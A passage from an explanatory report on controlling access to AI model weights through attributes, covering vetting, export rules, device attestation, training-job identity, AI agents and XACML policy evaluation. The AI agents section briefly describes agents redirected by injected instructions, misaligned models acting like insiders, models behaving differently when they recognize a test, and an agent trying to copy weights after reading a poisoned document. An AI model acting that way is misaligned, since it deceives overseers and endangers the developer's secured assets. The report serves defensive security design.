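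A presidential memorandum of June 2026 says agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would suit ABAC, since an access rule needs only the result of the vetting, not the reasons. However, an employee could lose her access because of a recommendation she can't see or contest.

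A company that adopts the five levels should keep a job's level separate from a person's clearance. If the access rule takes the level from a job title, an engineer who moves into a SenL-5 role can access the weights on her first day, before anyone has interviewed her references. Thiergart and colleagues permit provisional access during vetting, but only with additional safeguards. The example developer records each person's clearance, the date of the vetting for it and its expiry date, and does not change these when the person is promoted.

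A clearance is a prediction about someone's behavior, and it can be wrong. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both sold secrets to Moscow for years while holding high government clearances.

### Citizenship and export status

Citizenship is a poor predictor of whether someone will leak a file, but it can determine whether the company may legally show it to them. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign persons, so a company needs to record export status rather than citizenship.

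The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced a license requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from the congressional watchdog. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there should no longer be a general license requirement specific to weights.

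The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall. The company could not screen users by nationality, so it turned the models off for every customer.

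On June 26, the Commerce Secretary eased the restrictions in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter removed the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. For four days, the legality of a request depended on the user's nationality and employer and on the model. On June 30, a further letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports.

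It's unclear how far this power extends. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes a debate over whether existing law supports treating access to a model as a deemed export. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and did not need to. A developer should therefore prepare for another letter. It needs to know the export status of its staff and to give each model an attribute showing whether a license applies. It could then comply within minutes by changing the model's attribute, and most of its staff could continue working.

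Just Security argues that some of a model's outputs may count as controlled technology even when the model itself is unrestricted, for example during tests of its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. The risk is greatest for staff who use unreleased models. A company can apply for a license, but each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. Nationals of some partner countries qualify for exceptions, but Chinese nationals do not. Under the separate arms export rules, the policy is to refuse them licenses for technical data.

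Employment law, however, limits decisions based on citizenship or national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status against citizens, refugees and many permanent residents in hiring or firing. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by national origin in work assignments as well as in hiring. Both laws have exceptions for certain legal or national security requirements. A company that must comply with a specific export restriction is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that keeps all foreign-born staff away from its weights as a precaution.

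Such a precaution would also restrict many leading researchers. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States, as of July 2023, were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It recommends looking at contacts and conduct instead. One provision of the arms export rules already does this, permitting some transfers to foreign employees after screening for things like regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there. The results of such screening belong in a person's clearance, where they can count against US citizens too.

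The example developer's legal team keeps nationality records outside the access system. It gives the system a narrower attribute, such as "may use models under license 12: yes", with an expiry date. Managers therefore can't browse their colleagues' citizenship, and access rules can't test nationality where no law requires it.

### Device posture

A download puts a copy of the file on a particular machine, so the company needs to know what state that machine is in. Industry practice has been fairly loose. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware.

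On a managed laptop, the IT department installs a program that regularly reports to a company server the operating system version, any missing patches, and whether the disk is encrypted and the security software is running. The server checks the laptop against the company's inventory and publishes the results as attributes. However, malware with full control of the laptop can send a false report that shows no problems.

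Hardware attestation makes this kind of lying much harder. Many laptops contain a security chip with a secret key that never leaves it. As the laptop starts, each piece of software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next piece before running it, and the chip folds that hash into a register:

new register = hash(old register, hash of next program)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so malware that loads late can't erase the record of what loaded before it. The company's server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the register's value, and the server compares that value with the one expected from an approved system. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. Thiergart and colleagues would require a similar proof from the AI chips that process the most sensitive weights, so that anyone sending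 data to a chip can first check its identity and firmware.

It would be tedious to test all these facts in every access rule, so companies often condense them into a tier. Google's BeyondCorp system, for example, gives each device a trust tier and each internal service a minimum tier. The example developer uses four:

| Device tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown device, or no report in the past day |
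| 1 | In the company's inventory, with an encrypted disk |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus all critical patches and working security software |
| 3 | Tier 2, plus a valid hardware attestation since the last restart |

A device gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets in full. If the researcher's laptop passes attestation but lacks a critical patch, it is in tier 1. A points system might let the attestation make up for the missing patch, even though an attacker could still exploit the unpatched flaw.

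Even a tier 3 laptop may have an undiscovered flaw. Attestation covers what the laptop loaded at startup, so it can miss later attacks, and it doesn't identify who is typing. For the most sensitive weights, the best policy is probably to give no laptop access and keep the files on servers.

### Time, place and threat level

Environment conditions are the easiest attributes to collect and mostly the weakest. For example, a rule that blocks downloads at night would annoy researchers who are watching a training run, and a thief could wait until morning. Time of day is more useful for automated work with a fixed schedule, such as a backup job that should read checkpoints only between 2 and 4 a.m. The server has to supply the time, because anyone can change the clock on a laptop.

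Evidence of a person's location varies in strength. The network address of a request gives a rough idea of the country, but a traveler or a thief can route the connection through somewhere else. A door badge record is better evidence, though people lend badges and hold doors open. The strongest evidence is a request from a terminal in a locked room, on a network with no outside connections, because it must come from someone in the room. Thiergart and colleagues would let only SenL-5 staff into such rooms unescorted, and would require two authorized people to be present at all times. A company that counts who enters and leaves can use the number of people in the room as an attribute and refuse requests when it falls below two.

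Location also matters under export law. Sending a controlled file out of the United States is an export regardless of the recipient's nationality, so a US citizen who opens the file on her laptop in an overseas hotel may need a license she didn't need at home.

The security team sets a single threat level for the whole company or for one project. Raising it tightens many rules at once, for example by increasing the minimum device tier from 2 to 3 after a warning about attacks on AI developers. Lowering it again is difficult because nobody gets blamed for leaving it high, and if it stays high for a year, the strict rules become the normal ones.

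When the security team suspects a break-in at Elm, it declares an incident by setting "incident = Elm", and the access rules can then refuse all downloads of Elm files. A company should decide beforehand who is exempt, because investigators need to read the affected files and a training run that can't save its checkpoints may lose hours of expensive work. The example developer lets any security engineer on duty declare an incident but requires two people to agree to end one, because a thief would want to end it early. The attribute doesn't help against a break-in that nobody notices.

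### Training jobs and pipelines

Programs make most of the requests for model files. A training job reads datasets and writes checkpoints all day, and no person is present to log in. Traditionally, operators put a password or key in the program's configuration file, but these credentials often stay valid for years and work for anyone who copies them.

Workload identity replaces the stored key with a short-lived credential that the program gets when it starts. The open standard SPIFFE is one basis for such systems, and a typical one works like this:

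1. The server proves to an identity service which machine it is, often through its security chip.
2. A job starts and asks for a credential.
3. Trusted software on the server, rather than the job itself, checks which program is running and who launched it.
4. The identity service looks up these facts in a register of approved jobs and issues a credential that expires within, say, an hour.
5. The job presents the credential to the storage system, which reads the attributes from it.

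An automated job's attributes might be "project = Elm", "purpose = pretraining" and the hash of the approved code. The purpose attribute helps enforce restrictions on how a dataset may be used. For example, a pretraining job should not read the evaluation questions, even if the person who launched it may. The project lead approves the job's project and purpose, and the infrastructure team runs the register.

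The credential shows which code is running, but not whether the code is safe. A bigger problem is that researchers constantly need to change their code. If any Elm engineer can submit new code to a job that may read level 4 weights, then every Elm engineer can in effect read them, whatever her clearance. The company can require a review of all code that runs with such an identity, as the SL5 Standard does near the weights, or it can limit each job to the rights of the person who submitted it. The second option is easier for experiments, but a nightly pipeline that nobody launches by hand needs its own rights, limited to the few datasets it reads and writes.

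### AI agents

An AI agent is a program too, but its approved code doesn't determine what it will do. The model's next step depends partly on what it has just read, so instructions in a web page or a document in a dataset can redirect it. The agent may also misjudge what its user wants. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* warns that harm from a misaligned model inside a government agency could look just like harm from a human insider, and that insider-risk programs haven't yet adapted.

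For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to vetting a person is testing before deployment and continued monitoring, which Apollo Research recommends to the US government for models in high-stakes work. A company can record the result as a clearance for the agent, but the clearance should apply only to one version of the model with one set of tools, and a new version should be tested again before it gets one. The tests can also miss problems, especially if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

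Most agents at a developer work on someone's behalf. The simplest way to set this up is to let the agent use the researcher's login, which is a bad idea. The agent can then do everything she can, and the records can't distinguish its actions from hers. A better credential names both of them, so that the access rule can test the attributes of each. The agent's rights should be the overlap of three sets:

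allowed(request) = allowed(person) ∩ allowed(task) ∩ allowed(agent)

Suppose the researcher has clearance 3 and works on both Birch and Elm, so she can read files from both projects up to level 3. She asks an agent to find out why an Elm checkpoint did badly on a coding test. The task covers Elm's coding results and training logs, and the company has cleared this agent for level 2. The agent may therefore read those results and logs up to level 2, and nothing from Birch. If the explanation is in a level 3 log, she has to read it herself.

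Limiting an agent to the rights of the person it acts for prevents her from using it to fetch files she couldn't open herself. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. Export law is another reason for this limit. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note on the June order, warns that a company can make a deemed export if its internal tools or agents pass a foreign national's requests to a controlled model. The agent has no nationality, so its credential has to carry the person's export status through every tool between her and the model.

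Limiting the agent's access to what the task requires protects against the agent itself. If the agent reads a poisoned document and tries to copy the Birch weights, the request fails, even though the researcher could copy them herself. This limit is the hardest to set well. If she has to list every file in advance, she will soon grant the agent access to everything to save time, and if the agent writes its own list, the limit gives no protection. The best compromise is probably to use ready-made permissions for common tasks and ask her to approve anything unusual, though people tend to approve such requests without reading them.

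There is no settled standard for any of this. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and sought public comment on how existing identity standards could apply to them. The paper proposes a project but imposes no requirements, so developers still have to design these limits themselves.

Agents can also start other agents. Each should be able to pass on only the rights it holds, so that no agent in the chain has more access than the first. An agent that serves many people needs a separate memory for each project, or it may repeat something from a Birch conversation to someone on Elm. Agents may work on one task for days. If the researcher's Elm membership ends on August 31 while her agent is still reading logs, the agent's next request should fail, as hers would.

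## Combining attributes into one access rule

Once files have labels and requesters have attributes, a company must decide which combinations of the two should allow access. It writes this decision as a rule that software can apply to every request. The example developer uses one short rule to control who may read any checkpoint.

### The rule in words and symbols

NIST defines a policy as a function of the subject's attributes, the object's attributes, the operation and the environment conditions. Here, the function returns either permit or deny.

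The operation has no attributes of its own. Hu and colleagues treat it as a choice from a fixed set, such as read, write or delete, so a company can write a separate rule for each operation.

The example developer lets a subject read a checkpoint's weights if all of these conditions hold:

- The checkpoint's project is among the subject's projects.
- The subject's clearance is at least as high as the checkpoint's level.
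- If the checkpoint is at level 3 or 4, the requesting device has a valid hardware attestation.

In symbols, with s for the subject, o for the object and e for the environment:

permit(s, o, read, e) ⇔ project(o) ∈ projects(s) ∧ clearance(s) ≥ level(o) ∧ (level(o) ≤ 2 ∨ attested(e))

Here ∈ means "is one of", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The software refuses any request that doesn't meet the whole test.

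Together, the project and clearance conditions are the usual test of whether one label dominates another, applied to a checkpoint with a single project. "Level" means the secrecy level because the rule governs reading. A rule for writing would use the integrity level. The device counts as part of the environment here because it is neither the person nor the file, but treating it as a subject attribute would lead to the same decisions.

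The words "at least as high" in the rule matter. The sample policy in *EXTree* (2026), a paper on explaining access decisions, tests for exact values instead, so it admits an HR manager with low clearance and refuses one with medium clearance. That is harmless in a toy example, but a real rule requiring "clearance = 3" would lock out people with higher clearance.

### Five requests for one checkpoint

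Suppose five requests arrive to read a level 4 Elm checkpoint:

| Request | Project matches? | Clearance high enough? | Device attested? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm member with clearance 4, attested laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| The same person, unmanaged laptop | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| Elm member with clearance 2, attested laptop | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| Birch member with clearance 4, attested laptop | No | Yes | Yes | Deny |
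| Elm training job with no clearance value, attested server | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Open |

If nobody has assigned the training job a clearance, the comparison "clearance ≥ 4" is neither true nor false, and the rule doesn't determine whether the job gets access. Denying access might stop an expensive training run, but granting it would treat a missing clearance the same as a high one. Policy languages need an explicit way to handle missing attributes.

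Suppose the Birch member transfers to Elm. Elm's project lead adds her to the project, and her next request succeeds without anyone editing the rule or the checkpoint.

Changing the checkpoint's own attributes can have a wider effect. If the security team lowers the checkpoint from level 4 to level 2, the device condition no longer applies, and every member of Elm with clearance 2 or above can open the file on any machine. That includes the person on the unmanaged laptop and the Elm member with clearance 2. A company therefore has to control who can set attributes as carefully as it controls who can write rules.

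With access lists, someone would have to make such changes file by file. *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025) gives the example of a film service with age limits. When a user turned 13, the service would have to go through all its films and add her to the right lists.

### Role explosion

To get the same result with roles, the example developer would need a role for each combination of project, level and operation, such as "read Elm level 4". With read, write and delete as the operations, that makes:

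3 projects × 4 levels × 3 operations = 36 roles

Separate roles for each project and each level are not enough to enforce a rule that requires both, because someone who holds several roles normally gets the permissions of all of them. If an "Elm" role opened all Elm files and a "level 4" role opened all level 4 files, a person with both could also read level 4 files from Birch. With ordinary roles, a rule that requires two facts at once needs a combined role.

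A fourth project would add 12 roles, for a total of 48, and an administrator would have to create each new role and decide who gets it. The attribute rule would stay the same, because it doesn't name any project. Each further yes-or-no fact can double the number of roles. If the developer also wanted to distinguish attested devices from others, and people covered by an export license from everyone else, the original 36 roles would become 144.

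This growth is called role explosion, and it is worst when access depends on a relationship with a particular object. Jin, Sandhu and Krishnan, who developed a model that adds attributes to roles, mention hospitals that need a separate attending-doctor role for each patient.

In practice, many of the possible roles are unnecessary. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes how Dresdner Bank defined a role as an official position combined with a job function. The bank's 65 positions and 368 functions gave 23,920 possible roles, but it used only about 1,300 of them for about 40,000 users. For example, it had no secretaries who were also board members.

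The bank also kept the number of roles down by leaving some facts out of them. It had 1,459 branches, and in some applications the system checked an employee's branch separately, so that a financial adviser could not open accounts held at other branches. The branch was in effect an attribute, and building it into every role would have required far more roles. The bank also had no way to express limits such as authority to sign contracts up to 100,000 marks, and wanted this in its next system.

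A company could manage 36 roles without much trouble, so role explosion is a weak reason for a small developer to adopt ABAC. It becomes a stronger reason as the company adds attributes that change often, such as the state of a laptop, because the company would have to keep moving people between roles.

### The same problem with rules

Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, point out that replacing roles with attributes doesn't prevent exponential growth. If a decision depends on n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. In the worst case, a role-based system needs 2ⁿ roles and an attribute-based system needs 2ⁿ rules. With ten attributes, either system could need 1,024.

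The example developer avoids this because its rule compares attributes with each other. The condition project(o) ∈ projects(s) works for any number of projects. *Label-Based Access Control* (Biswas, Sandhu and Krishnan, 2016) distinguishes policies written as logical formulas, like the developer's, from policies that list the allowed combinations. If the developer listed its combinations of project, level and operation, it would again need 36 entries.

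Formulas save work only while the policy has a regular pattern. Suppose Alder admits contractors, Birch requires everyone to be in the office, and Elm makes an exception for its evaluation team. Each exception needs its own rule or an extra condition, and a one-line policy can grow to hundreds of lines. Kuhn and colleagues seem right about how large an attribute policy can become, even though it may start out much simpler than a set of roles.

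Their other objection is that attribute rules can make access hard to review. Designing a set of roles may take many months, but it is then easy to see who can do what. Attribute rules are quick to write, but to find out everything one employee may do, a reviewer might have to run a large set of rules in the exact order the system uses. Kuhn and colleagues warn that this can make it impossible to determine the risk of a given job, which is a serious drawback if the job involves access to weights.

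### Combining roles with attributes

Kuhn and colleagues propose using both, and describe three ways to do it:

- **Dynamic roles:** software looks at attributes such as the time of day and picks the person's role. The permissions still come from the role.
- **Attribute-centric:** the role becomes one more attribute for the rules to test and has no permissions of its own. This is flexible, but it loses much of the simplicity of roles as the company adds attributes.
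- **Role-centric:** roles set the most that a person may do, and attribute rules can only take permissions away.

In the role-centric design, a request succeeds only if it falls within both sets of permissions:

available permissions = P ∩ R

P contains the permissions from the person's active roles, and R contains those that the attribute rules allow. Suppose the example developer creates a role for each combination of project and clearance, 12 in all, and the role "Elm, clearance 4" lets its holder read every Elm checkpoint. The attribute rules handle only the device. On an unmanaged laptop, they allow levels 1 and 2, so the holder can read only Elm checkpoints at those levels. A reviewer can determine the most the holder could ever read by looking only at the role.

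Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a system with ten attributes, four that rarely change, such as a person's position or office, and six that change often. Building roles from the four stable attributes gives at most 2⁴ = 16 roles, and the other six give at most 2⁶ = 64 rules. The total is 80 roles and rules instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This assumes that the same 64 rules work for every role. If each role needed its own set, there would be 16 × 64 = 1,024 rules.

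The role-centric design is also somewhat less flexible. An engineer who needs Elm's files for a four-hour repair must first get a role that includes them, because no attribute rule can add a permission. A fourth project would still require four new roles.

The combination offers the example developer little at first, because anyone can see from its one rule that an Elm member with clearance 4 could read, at most, every Elm checkpoint. A developer with hundreds of rules would benefit more from a fixed upper limit for each job. A company that already uses roles could also add a device condition to them without replacing its whole system, which may be the most practical argument for a hybrid.

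### Older models written as attribute rules

Hu and colleagues describe access lists and roles as special cases of ABAC. In *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC* (2012), Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu present ABACα, a model designed to have "just sufficient" features to reproduce discretionary, mandatory and role-based access control.

In ABACα, an attribute is a function that takes a user, subject or object and returns either a single value, as in clearance(s) = 3, or a set, as in projects(s) = {Birch, Elm}. For each permission, such as read, a security architect writes one function that takes a subject and an object and returns true or false. Jin and colleagues note that systems with several policies may need a third answer, "don't know".

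The model separates users from subjects. A user is a person, and a subject is a session or program that the person starts. A session can therefore have fewer rights than its user, such as when a researcher on two projects logs in for only one of them.

With suitable attributes, each of the older models becomes a short test for reading:

| Model | Attributes | Reading allowed if |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary | readers(o): the users on the file's list | user(s) ∈ readers(o) |
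| Mandatory | clearance(s) and sensitivity(o): labels from one ordered system | sensitivity(o) ≤ clearance(s) |
| Role-based | roles(s): the session's active roles; readroles(o): the roles that may read the file | roles(s) and readroles(o) have a role in common |

Jin and colleagues put the roles in order so that senior roles can inherit the permissions of junior ones. A session can then read the file if one of its roles is the same as or senior to a role on the file's list.

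The models have quite similar tests for reading, and much of the difference between them is in who may change the attributes. ABACα has separate functions to control which attributes a session may start with, which attributes a new object may have, and how an object's attributes may later change.

In the discretionary version, the user who created a file may edit its list of readers. In the mandatory version, nobody can change an object's label, because the function for changing it always returns false. A session's clearance can't exceed its user's. The session may write only to files at its own level or higher, which stops a program from copying a secret into a file that people with lower clearances can open. In the role-based version, a user can switch roles on and off during a session, but only roles that she holds or inherits.

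The example developer's rule needs a small change to fit this model. ABACα has no environment conditions, and its rules can compare attributes only with each other, not with fixed values such as 2. The developer could record the device's tier as a subject attribute and give each checkpoint a minimum device tier, 3 for the two highest levels and 0 for the rest. The device condition then becomes:

minimumtier(o) ≤ devicetier(s)

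This version may even be better for daily use, because the security team could raise the requirement for one checkpoint without touching the rule.

Jin and colleagues showed that attributes can reproduce specific forms of the older models. For instance, their mandatory model assumes that labels never change, whereas the example developer has a procedure for lowering them. They left environment conditions, attributes that change through use, and separation of duties between people to later work. They also expected good attributes to be harder to design than roles, and thought this difficulty might come with the extra flexibility.

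### Exceptions and denials

ABAC's expressive power also depends on the policy language. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) studies languages in which each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", followed by permit or deny. It compares differently written policies by looking at the situations in which each one grants access. With n true-or-false conditions, there are 2ⁿ situations.

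The example developer's rule contains an "or", so in this form it becomes two rules:

- project matches ∧ clearance high enough ∧ level at most 2 → permit
- project matches ∧ clearance high enough ∧ device attested → permit

The policy depends on four conditions: whether the project matches, whether the clearance is sufficient, whether the sensitivity level is low, and whether the device is attested. It grants access when the first two conditions and at least one of the last two are met, which is true of three of the 16 possible combinations.

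If a language has only permit rules and can't test whether a condition is false, making another condition true can never take access away. Such a language can't express the developer's plan to refuse all downloads of Elm files during an incident there. In a language that supports it, the developer can add "and not incident" to both rules, or add a separate rule that denies access during an incident and overrides the others. Either way, the policy now covers 32 situations and still grants access in the same three, none of which involves an incident. Masoumzadeh and colleagues give a similar pair of policies that look different but have the same meaning.

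Masoumzadeh and colleagues caution that extra features in a policy language complicate policies and make administrators more likely to configure them wrongly. If a separate rule denies access during an incident, for example, someone who reads only the permit rules would think that Elm's files were still available. For model weights, the most important choice is probably to deny access when no rule applies. If someone then forgets to write a permit rule, colleagues are locked out and complain, whereas a forgotten deny rule in a system that permits by default exposes the file, and the company may not notice.

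### Limits that depend on past requests

A rule that tests only current facts can't limit someone's total downloads. Suppose a researcher asks for a different Elm checkpoint every day for a month. Her project, clearance and laptop stay the same, as do the checkpoints' labels, so the rule returns the same decision each time, even if she has copied most of the project's work.

The solution is to record the past in an attribute. Park, Zhang and Sandhu, in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control* (2004), describe attributes that the system itself changes whenever someone uses a file. One of their examples is Apple's original iTunes policy, which let a customer burn the same list of songs to CD ten times. The list has an attribute with the number of burns left, and the system subtracts one each time:

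permit burn only if available(o) ≥ 1

then set available(o) = available(o) − 1

A developer should count gigabytes rather than files, because a thief could split a model into pieces or ask for the largest files first. With a monthly cap of 50 gigabytes per person, the rule would be:

permit download only if used(s) + size(o) ≤ 50

then set used(s) = used(s) + size(o)

Staff could still download adapters and small models, but a 310 GiB model would exceed the cap. The system has to check and update the total in a single step, or two simultaneous requests could both pass before either is counted. It also has to update the total before the download starts and restore the allowance if the download fails. A group of insiders could still split the download among themselves, so a second counter on each project's files would be useful.

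Other sensible rules also depend on what a person has already accessed. Under the Chinese wall policy, which prevents conflicts of interest, an adviser may start with any company's files but can't open a competitor's afterward. Park and colleagues implement this with a rule that checks a list of the companies whose files the person has read. An AI developer could use the same idea to stop anyone who has read its secret evaluation questions from later choosing training data for the model.

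Their example of separating duties is a check that one employee prepares and a different employee must issue. The system stores the preparer's identity on the check and refuses to let the same person issue it. The example developer could do this when a team applies to lower a label, by storing the applicant's name with the request:

permit approval only if user(s) ≠ applicant(o)

*Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026) describes a policy language in which a rule can replace a requester's attribute when they perform an operation. The new attribute then permits a different operation.

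Existing standards vary in how well they support this. NIST's *Comparison of ABAC Standards for Data Services* (2016) compares XACML with a rival standard, Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), which stores its policy as a graph of users, files and attributes. XACML's decision software doesn't retain information between requests. NIST concluded that this limits the policies it can enforce and that XACML can't fully support the Chinese wall. A company could still keep a download counter in a separate database and give XACML the current total as an attribute. NGAC can instead update its own policy after an event such as someone reading a file.

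Memory also helps guard against copying, which defeats many rules that look sound. Suppose an Elm member may read an Elm checkpoint and write to a shared folder, and a Birch member may read that folder. If the Elm member, or malware on her laptop, copies the checkpoint to the folder, the Birch member can read the copy even if a rule explicitly denies that member access to the original.

In NGAC, an administrator can write a rule that, once a program reads a top secret file, stops it from writing to anything but top secret files. NIST notes that the restriction applies only to that program, so the same person can keep working on less sensitive files in another. But NGAC doesn't directly support environment conditions such as the threat level, so the example developer could not rely on it alone.

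## How XACML and its successor ACAL evaluate a request

The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) defines a language for writing access rules and describes the software that evaluates them. It supports environment conditions, so it can express the example developer's whole rule. It also has an explicit way to handle missing attributes, which the developer needs because its Elm training job has no clearance value.

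### One request from start to finish

Suppose an Elm researcher with clearance 4 asks to read a level 4 Elm checkpoint from her attested laptop. The current standard, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), divides the work among several components:

1. The policy enforcement point (PEP) intercepts her request. Here it is part of the storage server, so she can't reach the file without going through it.
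2. The PEP passes the request to a context handler, which translates it into XACML's standard form. At this stage it may contain only her username, the file's name and the operation "read".
3. The context handler sends the translated request to the policy decision point (PDP), which looks for policies that cover reading checkpoints.
4. Those policies test her projects and clearance, the file's project and level, and the state of her laptop. The PDP asks the context handler for these values.
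5. The context handler gets them from policy information points (PIPs), the sources of attribute values. At the example developer, these are the project lists, the security team's clearance records, the file catalog and the device inventory.
6. The PDP evaluates the policies and returns its decision, Permit, along with any duties that the PEP must carry out.
7. The context handler translates the answer back into the storage server's own format. The PEP carries out the duties and opens the file.

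Staff write the policies beforehand in a policy administration point (PAP), which makes them available to the PDP. The PAP takes no part in individual requests, but anyone who controls it can change the outcome of all of them.

The main benefit of this separation is that the company writes its rule once instead of once per system, because the storage server, the training cluster and the download tool can each have a PEP while sharing one PDP. The drawback is that the components have to trust each other. XACML has no built-in protection for the messages between them, so an attacker who can forge the PDP's answers can send "Permit". OASIS therefore advises PEPs and PDPs to authenticate each other.

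Time handling is a less obvious risk. The context handler must use the current time given in the request, and supplies its own only if the request has none. The PEP should therefore discard any time that comes from the requester's laptop.

### Rules, policies and policy sets

Every XACML rule has an effect, either Permit or Deny. It can also have a target and a condition, which determine when the effect applies. The target is a simple test that helps the PDP find relevant rules quickly, and it can compare attributes only with fixed values, as in "operation = read". The condition can be any true-or-false expression. A comparison between two attributes, such as the researcher's clearance and the file's level, must therefore go in the condition.

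A policy groups rules and has its own target and a combining algorithm, which turns the rules' results into one. A policy set groups policies in the same way, so the security team and a project lead can maintain separate policies that apply to the same file.

In simplified form, the example developer's policy looks like this:

```
policy: reading checkpoints
  target: type = checkpoint and operation = read
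  combining algorithm: deny-overrides

  rule 1: Permit if
      file's project is one of requester's projects
      and requester's clearance >= file's level
      and (file's level <= 2 or device is attested)

  rule 2: Deny if
      incident = file's project

  duty on Permit: log the requester, file and time
```

Rule 1 is the developer's usual rule for reading weights, and rule 2 closes a project's checkpoints during a suspected break-in.

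In XACML, the PDP receives an attribute's values as a bag, an unordered collection that may contain duplicates or be empty. A bag suits the project attribute, since a researcher on two projects has the bag {Birch, Elm} and rule 1 only checks whether the file's project is in it. Clearance should have a single value, so the rule's author has to choose what happens if the bag is empty or has more than one.

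One option is "one-and-only", a function that takes the single value out of a bag and produces an error if the bag is empty or has several values. The other is "any-of", which checks whether at least one value passes the test. Suppose an old database lists a researcher's clearance as 4, a newer one lists it as 2, and both values end up in the bag. With "any-of", she can read a level 4 checkpoint because of the outdated record. With "one-and-only", the comparison fails with an error, which is better for model weights because someone then has to correct the records.

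XACML calls the duty at the end of the policy an obligation. A PEP may grant access only if it can interpret and carry out every obligation that comes with the decision, so a storage server whose log is down has to refuse the download. Policies can also include advice, which the PEP may ignore, such as a message telling the researcher whom to ask for access.

The standard doesn't define any specific obligations, so the policy writers and the PEP's programmers have to agree on what each one means. For example, the developer could use an obligation to add a file's size to someone's monthly download total. The PEP would have to recheck the total while updating it, because the PDP would already have made its decision.

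The PDP can also skip an obligation. Suppose the developer had attached the logging obligation to only one of two rules that permit access. Some combining algorithms stop at the first Permit, and the PDP may evaluate the rules in any order, so it might never reach the rule with the obligation. The developer avoids this by attaching the obligation to the whole policy.

### Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate

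If a rule's target matches and its condition is true, the rule returns its effect, Permit or Deny. If either test fails, the rule returns NotApplicable. For example, when a Birch member asks for an Elm checkpoint, rule 1 returns NotApplicable rather than Deny, because it describes only when to permit access. If there is no incident, rule 2 also returns NotApplicable, and so does the policy.

OASIS strongly recommends adding a policy that turns NotApplicable results into Deny, but notes that many web servers treat them as permission. This is dangerous if the same file can have several names. A policy might protect everything in the folder "/elm/", but a request for "/public/../elm/", which leads to the same folder, may not match the policy's target. The result would then be NotApplicable, and such a server would return the file.

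The fourth result, Indeterminate, means that the PDP could not complete the evaluation, usually because of an error such as an unreachable database or a missing attribute. During evaluation, XACML 3.0 distinguishes three kinds according to what the result might have been without the error:

- Indeterminate{P} could have been Permit but not Deny.
- Indeterminate{D} could have been Deny but not Permit.
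- Indeterminate{DP} could have been either.

For instance, if rule 1 fails with an error, its result is Indeterminate{P}, because it could not have returned Deny. The combining algorithms use this information, but the PDP reports all three kinds to the PEP as plain Indeterminate.

### How the combining algorithms work

Deny-overrides goes through these steps and stops at the first that fits:

1. If any rule returns Deny, the result is Deny.
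2. If any returns Indeterminate{DP}, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If one returns Indeterminate{D} and another returns Permit or Indeterminate{P}, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If any returns Indeterminate{D}, the result is Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any returns Permit, the result is Permit.
6. If any returns Indeterminate{P}, the result is Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, the result is NotApplicable.

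The third step is the most important for security. If a rule that might have denied access fails with an error, a Permit from another rule is not enough to grant access. But an error in a rule that could only have permitted access doesn't stop another rule from permitting it.

Permit-overrides is deny-overrides with Permit and Deny exchanged. If any rule returns Permit, the result is Permit, even if every other rule returns Deny. Otherwise, if a rule that might have permitted access cannot be evaluated and another returns Deny, the result is Indeterminate{DP}.

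First-applicable evaluates a policy's rules in their written order and returns the first result other than NotApplicable, even if it is an error. It works like a firewall's rule list and is easy to follow, but inserting a new rule in the wrong place can change many decisions.

Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does and Deny in every other case, including errors, so it never returns NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule does and Permit in every other case.

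### The training job with no clearance

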